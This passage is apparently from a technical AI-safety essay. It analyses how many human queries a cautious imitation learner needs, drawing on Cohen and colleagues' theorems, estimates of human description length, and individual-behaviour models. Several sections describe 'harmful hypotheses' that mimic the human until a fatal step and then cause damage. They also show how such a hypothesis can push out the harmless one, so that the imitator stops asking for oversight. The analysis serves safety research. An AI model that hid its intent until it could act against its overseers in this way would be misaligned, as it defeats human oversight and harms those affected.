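Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, don't use a prior. They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They prove that, under this assumption alone, if the share of steps with queries tends to zero, the chance of catastrophe can still tend to one, even with a mentor who is always safe. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is easy to learn. One measure of this is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make if it sees every answer. In the valve example the dimension is 1 for any N, because the first mistake reveals the right day. An easily learned class therefore doesn't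 remove the need for N − 1 queries on its own. The assumption about similar situations is also needed, because it rules out a fatal exception among days that are otherwise alike. With both assumptions, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor tends to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. The bound on the number of queries has no factor of 1/w, but if situations are compared along n dimensions, it grows as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), up to smaller factors. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues lowers the exponent to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2).

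Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume instead that at least s of k given models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the algorithm abstains rarely only if the models overlap enough. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the imitator's rule of lowest probabilities, and abstaining corresponds to a query. In the earlier table of three policies, A and B were in the top set and the imitator queried 30% of the time. With R = 3 it would query 2.7% of the time, but it would accept the offer on its own 83% of the time, even if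 the human would accept only 60% of the time. The algorithm doesn't learn from its abstentions, so the theorem doesn't limit how many there are over time.

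## How large do the bounds become when a human takes billions of bits to specify?

The travel agency simulation provides a real number of queries to compare with the theorem's limit. The human policy there takes about 19 bits. The employee has 17 actions, namely the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no answers and, when no client wants a restaurant, doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^(-14), and the posterior weights they publish imply that all 531,441 policies began with equal weight. For one question about the third client, to which the employee had said yes 18 times out of 18, the weights of the three possible probabilities (1/3, 2/3 and 1) are in the ratio (1/3)^18 to (2/3)^18 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires if they started out equal. The limit on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities is therefore

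s = 17 × (10^14)^3 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^50.

The actual sum of θ³ over a run was at most about 487 on average, because θ³ never exceeds θ and the expected sum of θ equals the expected number of queries. The bound is more than 10^47 times larger.

For a run of 32,768 steps, the theorem gives an upper bound of t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) = 1,024 × 6 × 10^16, or about 6 × 10^19 queries. The imitator actually averaged 487 queries, give or take 53, and could not have made more than 32,768. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only after s steps, which would take about 7 × 10^33 years on a machine that took a billion steps a second.

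The very small α accounts for much of this. With α at w/100, s would be 3 × 10^31, still far beyond any real run. The valve example shows that no general guarantee could set a limit below 1/w − 1 queries, which here would be 531,440, or 16 times the number of steps in the run.

### Why the imitator asked 487 times

If the true probability of a yes to some question is 1/3 and a rival policy puts it at 2/3, each answer changes the ratio of the two policies' weights by a factor of two. Two answers out of three favor the true policy, so an answer provides a third of a bit of evidence on average. The rival drops out of the top set once the evidence against it reaches log2(1/α), or 46.5 bits, which takes about 140 answers. Answers about one client carry no information about the others, so three clients need about 420. The real average is close to this rough estimate but higher, partly because the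 imitator keeps asking about a client until it has settled the slowest of the four questions.

The published weights for the second client's case are from one run after 1,000 steps, when the employee had answered 44 of that client's requests. The true policy gives the combination no, yes, no, yes a probability of 22%. Policies in the top set give it probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator picks it with the lowest of these, 11%. The same calculation for the other combinations leaves a 63% probability that the imitator queries the employee about this client's request.

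The simulation also tested whether the imitation was good enough for the clients. A client quits if the recommendations so far make some other set of four probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the set the client wants. If the answer should always be yes, a single no makes the client quit. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. This is weak evidence by itself, since even if each run had a 10% chance of a departure, all 20 would pass without one about 12% of the time. But by the theorem on the top set, the probability that the true policy ever drops out is at most α/w, or about five in a billion. While it remains in the top set, the imitator never says no where the employee would always say yes.

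### How many bits does a person take?

Nobody has measured the description length of a human policy, but estimates of related quantities range from about ten million bits to more than 10^16.

The smallest estimate covers only language. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, compare how uncertain a learner is about each part of English before and after learning it. Their best guess for an average adult is 12.5 million bits, with a lower bound of 0.8 million and an upper bound of 41 million. Almost all of this is word meaning, for which they assume 40,000 words, each with a position in a 300-dimensional space, at one bit per dimension. Grammar takes only about 700 bits. The estimate leaves out knowledge of intonation, how conversations work, and which words tend to follow which.

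In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research used experiments to estimate how much information people hold in long-term memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the time spent memorizing. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat over 10^9 bits in a lifetime. Merkle considers this total, which excludes skills such as riding a bicycle, accurate to within a factor of ten.

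In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) survey the speed of human behavior and report rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second, many of them near 10. An advanced typist enters about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Competitors who memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded take in about 12 bits per second. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits. Zheng and Meister add at most 6 × 10^9 bits for the genome, which has three billion bases of two bits each. Both figures are generous, since people sleep and most of the genome doesn't shape the brain.

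Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives much larger numbers. Zheng and Meister multiply 10^14 synapses by 5 bits for the strength of each and get 5 × 10^14 bits. They call this a vast overestimate of what a brain stores, because it assumes that every combination of strengths would produce a working brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates 1.7 × 10^16 bits, from 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each. The 100 bits also cover which neurons a synapse connects, its type and its location.

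The only figure for the prior weight itself comes from Paul Christiano, who wrote in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that it was probably less than 2^(-10^14). At that weight, describing the human's policy would take more than 10^14 bits. Christiano didn't derive the number in the comment, but it matches the usual estimate of the number of synapses in the human brain.

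| What the estimate covers | Bits | Main reason it may be wrong for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10^7 | omits all other knowledge |
| Long-term memory | 10^9 | omits skills and the means of using memories |
| Genome | 6 × 10^9 | counts bases that have no effect on the brain, omits experience |
| A century of nonstop learning | 3 × 10^10 | assumes nobody sleeps or forgets |
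| Christiano's figure | over 10^14 | no derivation |
| Strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10^14 | counts differences that may not affect behavior |
| Complete wiring | 1.7 × 10^16 | the same, in more detail |

The smaller estimates measure stored information, but a policy has to turn that information into actions. A program could in principle grow a simulated brain from a genome and a record of experience, but it would also need a model of how brains develop and far more computing time than the linear-time programs that Cohen and colleagues consider. The larger estimates are also incomplete. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats a brain's wiring and the rules by which neurons respond and change as separate problems, and its 1.7 × 10^16 bits cover only the wiring. The rules probably add little to the program's length, because they are much the same in everyone.

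### Specifying a brain and specifying answers

An imitator only has to give the right probability for each available action, so it doesn't have to reproduce the human's brain. Even a minimal brain emulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), must include at least 95% of the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and run on the timescale on which neurons fire. Two brains that would always give the same probabilities have the same policy, so their other differences add nothing to the length of the policy's description.

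The choice of actions therefore matters a great deal. When Zheng and Meister compute the typist's 10 bits per second, they ignore how hard and how long the typist presses each key. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the 10 bits per second as the rate at which people select among outcomes that matter to the task, and adds that much of the complexity of behavior can lie in the body, in lower-level neural control and in the surroundings. An imitator can leave all of that out if it chooses words, but not if it moves a robot's limbs as a person would move their own. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, accepts the figure for conscious tasks but notes that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

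The human policy for a narrow task might take far fewer bits than any figure in the table, but the theorem requires its probabilities to be exactly right. The travel agency policy takes 19 bits only because each of its twelve probabilities is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If each could take any of 1,024 values, the policy would take 120 bits. A real employee's choices may also depend on last week's complaint, a meal ten years ago or how the employee slept, and a policy that ignores these influences is only approximately right. Cohen and colleagues' theorems do not cover lists that contain only an approximation of the human. As they stand, the theorems may therefore require, even for a simple job, a description closer in length to the whole person's than to the job's.

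### Three ways to grow

The table compares three ways a limit on queries could depend on the description length b. The first, a linear law, would resemble Solomonoff's bound on prediction error. The second, 2^b, is the worst case for deterministic policies of equal weight. The third is the growth of s in the main theorem when α is a fixed fraction of w. The table omits constant factors, which would multiply the last column by 48 million for two actions and α = w/100. Working time again assumes one query a minute.

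| Bits (b) | Working time for b queries | 2^b | 2^(4b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 minutes | 1 million | 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 10^301 | 10^1204 |
| 10^9 | 8,300 years | a number with 301 million digits | a number with 1.2 billion digits |
| 10^14 | 830 million years | a number with 30 trillion digits | a number with 120 trillion digits |

The number in the last column for 10^9 bits would fill about 800 books of 500 pages each if printed at 3,000 digits per page.

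For the two exponential laws, it hardly matters which estimate of a person's description length is right, because even the 700 bits for grammar are too many. Mollica and Piantadosi point out that 697 bits distinguish about 10^210 possible grammars, whereas the universe has about 10^80 atoms. The fourth power of 10^210 is 10^840.

We can also compare the laws by fixing the number of steps and finding the longest policy for which each limit is smaller than that number. The second column of the next table assumes a trillion steps. The third assumes a machine that has taken 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, or about 4 × 10^35 in total.

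| Limit on queries | Longest policy, a trillion steps | Longest policy, 4 × 10^35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| one query per bit | 10^12 bits | 4 × 10^35 bits |
| 1/w queries | 39 bits | 118 bits |
| main theorem, two actions, α = w/100 | 3 bits | 23 bits |

Specifying one of the clerk's eight refund limits takes only three bits, but the theorem's bound after a trillion steps is still about 590 billion queries, or 59% of the steps. If the bound were 1/w, the machine that started at the Big Bang would not quite have reached it for the travel agency policy with more precise probabilities.

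Under the linear law, the time the human spends answering depends heavily on the estimate of description length. The 12.5 million bits of English correspond to 104 years of answering, the 3 × 10^10 bits of a century's learning to 250,000 years, and the complete wiring of a brain to 140 billion years. Vanessa Kosoy's rule for deterministic humans would also need more queries than the description has bits. Kosoy estimates that it takes log2(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, which is more than log2(1/δ) for any limit ε on the weight of harmful hypotheses. Since δ can't exceed the true policy's prior weight, log2(1/δ) is at least as large as the description length.

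These times assume that each answer settles one bit, but people can express much more than one bit in a minute. If the human answered in free text at 10 bits per second, and every bit gave the imitator new information about the policy, an eight-hour working day would supply 288,000 bits. The human could then convey the 12.5 million bits of English in about two months and 10^9 bits in about 14 years. Conveying a century's learning would still take more than 400 years, and 10^14 bits would take 1.4 million years. Much of what people write is predictable or depends on chance, so these times are optimistic for an imitator that has to learn everything. But the imitator can stop asking before it has identified the policy if the remaining policies give the same answers in the situations that arise.

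A larger staff would also help. Ten thousand people each answering one query a minute would finish 10^9 queries in ten months. But the theorem has a single demonstrator, so the whole staff would have to count as that demonstrator, and its policy would include who answers when and how each person behaves.

### What the theorem on unlikely events can exclude

The size of s also affects the theorem on unlikely events. Its derivation leads to the inequality

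q ≤ p × exp((t² × s/q)^(1/3)),

where p is again the event's probability under the human, and q its probability with the imitator in place and the true policy always in the top set. No probability exceeds one, so the inequality rules out nothing if q = 1 satisfies it. Substituting q = 1 gives

1 ≤ p × exp(t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)), or p ≥ exp(−t^(2/3) × s^(1/3)).

If an event is at least this probable under the human, the inequality allows the imitator to cause it with certainty, so it limits only rarer events. The exponent is the same t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) that limits the number of queries, so a weak bound on queries gives an exponentially weak bound on danger. The published formula approximates the solution from above, so it can't give a tighter bound.

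In the simulation the exponent is 6 × 10^19, so the theorem constrains only events with a probability below about 10^(-2.7 × 10^19) when the employee answers. The bad event in the simulation, a client's departure, is far too likely for the theorem to constrain. If a client wants a yes to some question with probability 2/3, the employee's own answers have a 1/128 chance of someday making a probability of 1/3 look more than 100 times as likely as 2/3, and the client would then quit.

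The trivial argument that each step can at most double the probability of a history gives a much better bound here than the theorem. It limits events whose probability is below 2^(-32,768), or about 10^(-9,864). For a policy of 10^9 bits and a million steps, the doubling argument limits events rarer than 10^(-301,030), while the theorem limits only events so rare that the exponent of their probability has about 400 million digits.

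A tighter bound on queries would improve this only to a point. In a run where the query probabilities add up to 487, a history can be up to e^487, or about 10^211, times as probable under the imitator as under the human. So even if the real number of queries were known in advance, this argument would be useful only for events rarer than about one in 10^211. If a policy of 10^9 bits needed just one query per bit, the factor could have 434 million digits. The argument assumes that the imitator increases the event's probability as much as it can at every step, and there was no sign of this in the simulation. But a useful guarantee about, say, one-in-a-million events would need a different argument as well as fewer queries.

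Two of the earlier guarantees don't contain s. The true policy still stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, and as long as it does, the imitator never takes an action that the human would never take. For a policy of 10^9 bits, these guarantees require α below 2^(-10^9), and the number of policies in the top set could then have more than 301 million digits.

### A loose bound or a slow algorithm?

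The theorem's bound could be large because it is loose or because the imitator actually asks that often. In the simulation, the bound is clearly loose.

However, a simulation with only one policy length can't show how the number of queries grows with length. Its list is also easy to learn from, because the same questions keep coming up, the rival probabilities differ by at least a third, and no policy matches the employee for years before diverging. The valve example uses the same rule for asking and needs 1/w − 1 queries, so the algorithm itself is slow there and a better proof couldn't reduce the number.

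Even an easy list may not stay easy as it gets longer. Suppose the agency has more clients, each with four questions and the same three possible probabilities. Every client adds 6.3 bits to the employee's policy. The threshold α has to stay below w, so it shrinks with every client too. If α is w/100, the imitator needs about b + 6.6 bits of evidence to drop a rival policy that is wrong about just one question. At three answers per bit, the total for all clients is roughly

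3 × (b/6.3) × (b + 6.6) queries,

which grows with the square of the description length. For three clients this gives about 230 queries. For 1,000 bits, or 158 clients, it gives about 480,000 queries, which would take one person four years. For 10^9 bits it gives 5 × 10^17 queries, or about four trillion years. This is tiny compared with an exponential bound but still useless to anyone who has to answer.

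The square arises because the rule for the top set applies α to whole policies. To dismiss a doubt about one client's taste for Michelin stars, the imitator needs enough evidence to outweigh the improbability of everything it has to learn about the other clients. An imitator with a separate list and threshold for each client could avoid this. If the thresholds kept the total risk of losing a true policy at 1%, it would need roughly 9,600 queries for 1,000 bits, or 20 working days. For 10^9 bits it would need 2 × 10^10 queries, or about 160,000 years. But its designers would have to know in advance that the clients are unrelated. An employee who learns from one client's complaint and treats the next client differently has a policy that can't be divided by client.

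## Can a better prior or earlier training reduce the number of queries?

Every query bound that depends on the prior shrinks when the true human policy has more prior weight, so designers might try to raise that weight before the imitator starts work. But prior weights sum to one, so at most 1/w policies can each have a weight of w or more. A prior can therefore make some people's policies easier to learn only by making other policies harder.

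In the clerk example, each of the eight refund limits has a weight of 1/8 and takes three bits to describe. Designers who believe that firms often choose £50 could give that limit a weight of 1/2, so that it takes one bit. The other seven would share the remaining weight equally and take 3.8 bits each. If half of all clerks have a £50 limit, the average description falls to 2.4 bits. If the eight limits are equally common, the average rises to 3.5 bits, and no prior could bring it below three. Designers therefore need knowledge about people to choose a better prior.

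Even a prior built from perfect knowledge of people might not keep the number of queries low. Suppose the designers had a list with exactly one policy for each of the world's eight billion people, and gave the policies equal weights. Specifying the human's policy would then take only 33 bits. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining people, 33 answers would identify the right one. But if each answer eliminated only one person, as with the hypotheses about the plant operator's valve, the imitator could need almost eight billion answers. The prior weight is the same in both cases, but the number of answers differs because it depends on how the policies disagree. With two actions and α at a hundredth of w, the main theorem's limit on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities would be 2 × 10^47.

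### Observing the human first

Cohen and colleagues suggest an informal remedy for the bound's dependence on w. The imitator first queries the human at N steps in a row, then uses its posterior weights as the new prior. Bayes' rule works the same way whether a weight comes from earlier answers or from the designers, so the theorems apply afresh from step N + 1, with the true policy's posterior weight in place of w. The designers can choose a new α to match. The N initial queries count toward the total number of queries.

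How much this helps depends on the policies. Cohen and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, half of the policies confidently predict one action and half predict another, so an answer roughly doubles the true policy's weight. In the other, many policies of similar weight agree with the true one almost everywhere, except that one differs at the first step, another at the second, and so on. The table shows both cases for 2^20 deterministic policies of equal weight, with two actions and α always set to a hundredth of the true policy's current weight.

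| Answers before the imitator starts | True weight, if each answer eliminates half | s | True weight, if each answer eliminates one policy | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,048,576 | 6 × 10^31 | 1/1,048,576 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 5 × 10^19 | 1/1,048,566 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 20 | 1 | 7 × 10^7 | 1/1,048,556 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 × 10^7 | 1/1,047,576 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 524,288 | 1 | 7 × 10^7 | 1/524,288 | 4 × 10^30 |

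At the first extreme, only the true policy is left after 20 answers and the imitator never asks again, although the formula still gives a limit of 72 million queries. At the second, half a million answers only double the true policy's weight.

Pre-training saves no queries in either case, because the policies disagree at each of these steps and a cautious imitator would have asked anyway. But it gives the human full control during the riskiest period, and it improves the bound for the time afterwards if the designers raise α.

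Raising α is risky, however, because the designers can see all the posterior weights but don't know which one belongs to the true policy. In Koen Holtman's example, all ten billion policies still have equal weights after any amount of pre-training before the fatal moment. If the designers raised α from 10^(-11) to 10^(-4) because a million answers had been uneventful, the true policy would almost certainly drop out of the top set.

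### How much an answer can teach

Pre-training is also limited by the amount of information in an answer. The imitator's expected information gain from an answer can't exceed its uncertainty about that answer, which is at most log2|A| bits for |A| possible actions. This limit is one bit with two actions, 4.1 bits with the travel agency's 17 actions, and 20 bits with a million actions.

A particular answer can give much more information than average. If the policies that predicted it held only a millionth of the weight, their weight increases by about 20 bits, even when there are only two actions. But the imitator must consider such answers very unlikely, so they don't raise the average over all the humans it thinks possible.

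When the human answers randomly, the average is usually well below the limit. Suppose two equally probable policies say yes with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Yes and no are then equally likely, but most of this uncertainty comes from the human's randomness, so the answer provides on average only 0.08 bits of information about which policy is true.

If the human's policy is one of 2^(10^9) equally probable policies, identifying it takes 10^9 bits. With two actions, each answer provides at most one bit, so pre-training that identifies the policy requires at least a billion answers on average. At one answer a minute and £20 an hour, they would cost about £330 million. Time is the larger problem, because one person would have to give all the answers, which would take about 8,300 years of work. With a million actions, at least 50 million answers would still be needed, or about 420 years of work.

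Records of what the human did before the imitator existed could supply some of the information without any queries. Someone who writes 5,000 words a day produces about 30,000 characters. At roughly one bit per character, they would need 91 years to produce 10^9 bits, even if none of those bits were due to chance.

### Does learning stay fast?

The number of queries may still be small if most wrong policies fail early, as Cohen expected in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen called this the logarithmic phase and was not convinced that it ever ends. If it does, the true policy's weight would by then be roughly its original weight divided by that of the harmful hypotheses, which could be far larger than the starting weight of 2^(-10^14) that Christiano had in mind.

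Cohen thought the phase might continue partly because harmful hypotheses would have different goals. To affect the world differently, they must make different false predictions, so even those that err at the same moment would disagree with each other.

Christiano replied that the phase must end if there are any harmful hypotheses at all. A competent one would err so rarely that it probably wouldn't do so during any feasible period of training. Until it errs, the ratio of its weight to the true policy's doesn't change. If the true policy starts with a weight of 2^(-30), and harmful hypotheses that copy it throughout pre-training have a total weight of 2^(-20), the true policy's weight can't rise above 1/1,025 however long pre-training lasts. The main theorem's limit would then still be about 5 × 10^19.

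For deterministic policies, the separate theorem that Christiano wanted about fast early learning could start from the assumption that every answer eliminates at least a fixed share c of the weight still on wrong policies. Suppose the designers delete all policies lighter than the true one. After m answers the wrong policies have a total weight below (1 − c)^m, and once this is no larger than w, none can be left. The number of queries is therefore at most

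ln(1/w) / ln(1/(1 − c)), rounded up.

For a 20-bit policy, the bound is 20 queries if c is one half and 1,380 if c is 1%. It is proportional to the policy's description length, as one would hope. But harmful hypotheses that err one at a time violate the assumption, so the theorem would not cover the case that worries Christiano.

### One person, given many others

A prior can include knowledge that comes from other people. The conditional description length of a person's policy is the number of bits needed to specify it given other information, such as a record of how thousands of people behave. If designers build a model of that record into the prior's code, it already covers what people have in common, and they only need enough further bits to distinguish this person from the rest.

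In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, for example, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than 244 million online chess games by 47,864 players. It has 15.7 million parameters, plus five million in small added modules that all players share. A set of 256 numbers for each player determines how the modules combine. For a new player, the researchers can freeze everything else and fit only these numbers, using 100 games.

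At 16 bits per number, the shared part takes about 330 million bits and each player's part takes 4,096. If the imitator needed one query per bit, it could learn a player's part in nine working days. If it needed 1/w queries, the number of queries would have 1,234 digits. Conditional description therefore makes the number of queries practical if it grows linearly with the number of bits, but not if it grows exponentially.

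The 256 numbers differ enough between players to identify them. When Omi and colleagues fitted the numbers to 100 games by an unnamed player and looked for the closest match among all 47,864 players, they found the right one 94.4% of the time. But the models for individual players matched only 45% to 69% of the players' moves, so identifying a player is much easier than predicting every move they make.

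Earlier chess models of individual players needed about 5,000 games per player, or around 1,000 hours of play, to improve on a general model. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needed fewer. They first trained their model on selected players with long records. For a new player, they find similar players in this group, start from a weighted average of their descriptions and adjust it to the new player's games. With 20 games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 51.5% to 53.2%.

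Perplexity, which measures uncertainty as a number of equally likely moves, fell from 4.53 for the general model to 4.30 with 20 games from the player and 4.19 with 2,500. In bits, uncertainty per move started at about 2.2 and fell by about 0.08 with 20 games and 0.11 with 2,500. Twenty games provide only about 800 positions, so the total saving over them is roughly 60 bits. Bayes' rule would not favor a description that used more bits than it saved, so the useful part of what the model learned from these 20 games probably takes a few dozen bits rather than thousands.

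### Interviews, surveys and experiments

Other research tests models of people on a much wider range of decisions than chess, which has fixed rules and enormous records. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

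The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the participants' actual choices. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. It also did better than Llama in types of experiment absent from the training data, including one on logical reasoning.

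Centaur describes people in general. It can adapt to a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, but it has no separate record of who the participant is. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated particular individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they later revised with newer models. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys, played five economic games for real money and repeated the tests two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model various kinds of information about each person, withheld the answers they were testing, and asked it to answer as that person would.

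| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Average error in economic games (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None: most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, personal information closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of simulations given only demographics and the person's own consistency. It didn't improve accuracy in the games, where no simulation clearly beat guessing the average choice.

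The simulations also give an idea of the conditional description length of a person's policy. A language model that answers from a transcript is a policy, and if the model is built into the prior's code, only the transcript has to be specified. The average transcript had 6,491 words, or roughly 39,000 bits at one bit per character. Removing 80% of the interview, which left about 8,000 bits, lowered accuracy on the survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A fifth of the interview therefore gives most of the improvement, but the model still gets many answers wrong even with the full interview.

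Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit from personal data. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its predictions with what the same people did in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Accuracy, measured by how close the answers were on each scale, averaged 74.8%, compared with 74.6% with demographics alone, 73.4% with no personal information and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between people and their simulations averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 with demographics alone.

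The choice of questions may explain part of the difference between the two results. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested many outcomes that were further from the information the model had about the person. An imitator that acts for years would also regularly face unfamiliar situations, so the weaker results are at least as relevant to it as the stronger ones.

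### Accuracy is not a prior weight

Designers can't determine from these results what value of w to use. Suppose a human accepts 70% of offers at random. A policy that always predicts acceptance is right 70% of the time, and so is the true policy if we score only its most probable action. But the policy that always predicts acceptance assigns zero probability to refusal, so Bayes' rule eliminates it the first time the human refuses. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also criticizes the usual measure of chess models, the share of matching moves, because it doesn't capture the natural variability of human decisions.

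Log-likelihood avoids this problem, but it measures how well a policy predicts after training, while prior weight also depends on how many bits it takes to describe the policy. Centaur's training added parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's 70 billion, which take about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. If the improvement of 0.14 per choice applied to all 10.7 million choices, the added parameters would save only about 2.2 million bits in encoding those choices. Under a prior that counts 16 bits per parameter, the original Llama would therefore still have more posterior weight after all this evidence. A code that described the change more briefly, for example by specifying the data and the training procedure, would give Centaur's policy a much larger prior weight without changing its predictions.

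Past accuracy also can't distinguish the true policy from one that matches it until next year and then diverges. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's predictive success shows that it works as a human mind does. The query theorem doesn't require a human-like mechanism, but if we don't know how a model works, it's harder to argue that it will remain accurate outside the experiments.

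### Near-duplicates

Prior weight can also be misleadingly small. Suppose the human accepts offers with a probability of exactly 0.7, and the list contains a thousand equally weighted policies with probabilities between 0.6995 and 0.7005, including the exact one. Which of these policies is true hardly matters to anyone the human deals with. But if their total weight is 1/10, the exact policy has a weight of only 1/10,000. If α is a fixed fraction of w, s is then about 10^12 times larger than it would be if a single policy in this range held the full 1/10.

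Such splitting doesn't affect the Bayes mixture, because it adds up the predictions of all the similar policies. Designers can do the same within the list by replacing the thousand policies with a single policy of weight 1/10 that is the Bayes mixture of the thousand. The pooled policy's total KL divergence from the exact one is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, over all time, by the argument behind Solomonoff's bound. In general, pooling k equally weighted policies multiplies the weight by k and adds at most ln k in total prediction error.

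If the policies are identical, pooling them has no downside. A list of all programs contains many such duplicates, since adding an instruction that never runs lengthens a program without changing its behavior. But no general method can determine whether two programs always behave alike, so designers can't find all the duplicates.

Pooling policies that are merely similar also removes the exact human policy from the list. This is a problem because Cohen and colleagues' theorems assume that the list includes it.

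### When no policy is exactly right

Ordinary Bayesian prediction tolerates an approximation. Suppose the best policy on the list has a prior weight v and an average KL divergence of d from the human per decision. The mixture gives any sequence of decisions at least v times the probability that this policy gives it, so over n decisions

expected total error ≤ ln(1/v) + n × d.

A short, slightly wrong description of a person can be more useful for prediction than a long, exact one. If the human accepts with probability 0.7 and a 20-bit policy assigns a probability of 0.69, d is about 0.000235, and the limit is 16 after 10,000 decisions and 249 after a million. If the exact policy is also on the list but takes 1,000 bits, its limit is 693, which is higher than the approximation's limit for the first 2.9 million decisions.

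The query theorem has no such tolerance. Suppose the list has only two policies, with equal weights. At every step, one accepts with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The human alternates between accepting and declining on successive queries, so the two weights are equal again after every second answer. With α at 0.01, both policies stay in the top set forever, and the imitator queries at 80% of steps. The sum of the cubed query probabilities is therefore infinite, even though the human's behavior is simple.

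The guarantee about the top set also fails, which is more dangerous. Suppose the best harmless policy gives 0.69, while a harmful one gives the exact 0.7 until it predicts a damaging action. Suppose also that they start with equal weights and α is 10^(-14). Each answer favors the harmful policy by 0.000235 on average, so the harmless one drops out of the top set after about 137,000 answers. This takes about 14 million steps, because the two policies differ by one percentage point and the imitator therefore asks at only 1% of steps. After that, the imitator doesn't ask when the harmful policy errs, because no other policy is left in the top set. Making α ten times smaller delays this by only about 9,800 answers.

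Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either. They don't prove this, and the example shows that a proof would need a further condition. They leave approximate realizability to later research, and no later paper appears to have proved a query bound for it.

In the 2021 discussion, one participant worried that the neural networks in an ensemble would share the same errors, so that none of them would represent the human. Cohen agreed that this could happen and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Park and colleagues' simulations shared such an error in the economic games. Those built from demographics and those built from interviews and surveys were, on average, almost equally biased towards the choice that earns the most money. An imitator whose top set contained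 only such models could be confidently wrong about a generous person and not ask, because the models would agree with each other.

Kosoy proposed using infra-Bayesianism to handle the lack of an exact policy. In this framework, a hypothesis can leave some probabilities open within limits, so it could describe only the parts of the world that the available computing power can model. Kosoy thought the approach could also work for a series of imitators that each learn from the one before, but said some details of the framework still had to be worked out. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether it would work. The discussion contains no theorem about the number of queries based on this approach.

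A simple example shows the tradeoff such a theorem would involve. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that the human accepts offers with a probability between 0.69 and 0.71. If the imitator uses the lowest probability in this range for each action, it accepts 69% of the time, declines 29% and queries 2%. As long as the human's acceptance probability stays within the range, the imitator never takes either action on its own more often than the human would. But the 2% doesn't shrink with experience, so the imitator averages 20,000 queries per million steps. A narrower range would reduce the queries but increase the risk that the human's real behavior lies outside it.

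## What if harmful hypotheses are simpler than the true human policy?

As long as a harmful hypothesis copies the human, its weight relative to the true policy's stays the same. Once the answers have eliminated every hypothesis that predicts badly, the remaining hypotheses have posterior weights proportional to their priors. If the surviving harmful hypotheses together started with r times the true policy's weight, the true policy's posterior weight is 1/(1 + r), no matter how many answers the imitator has received.

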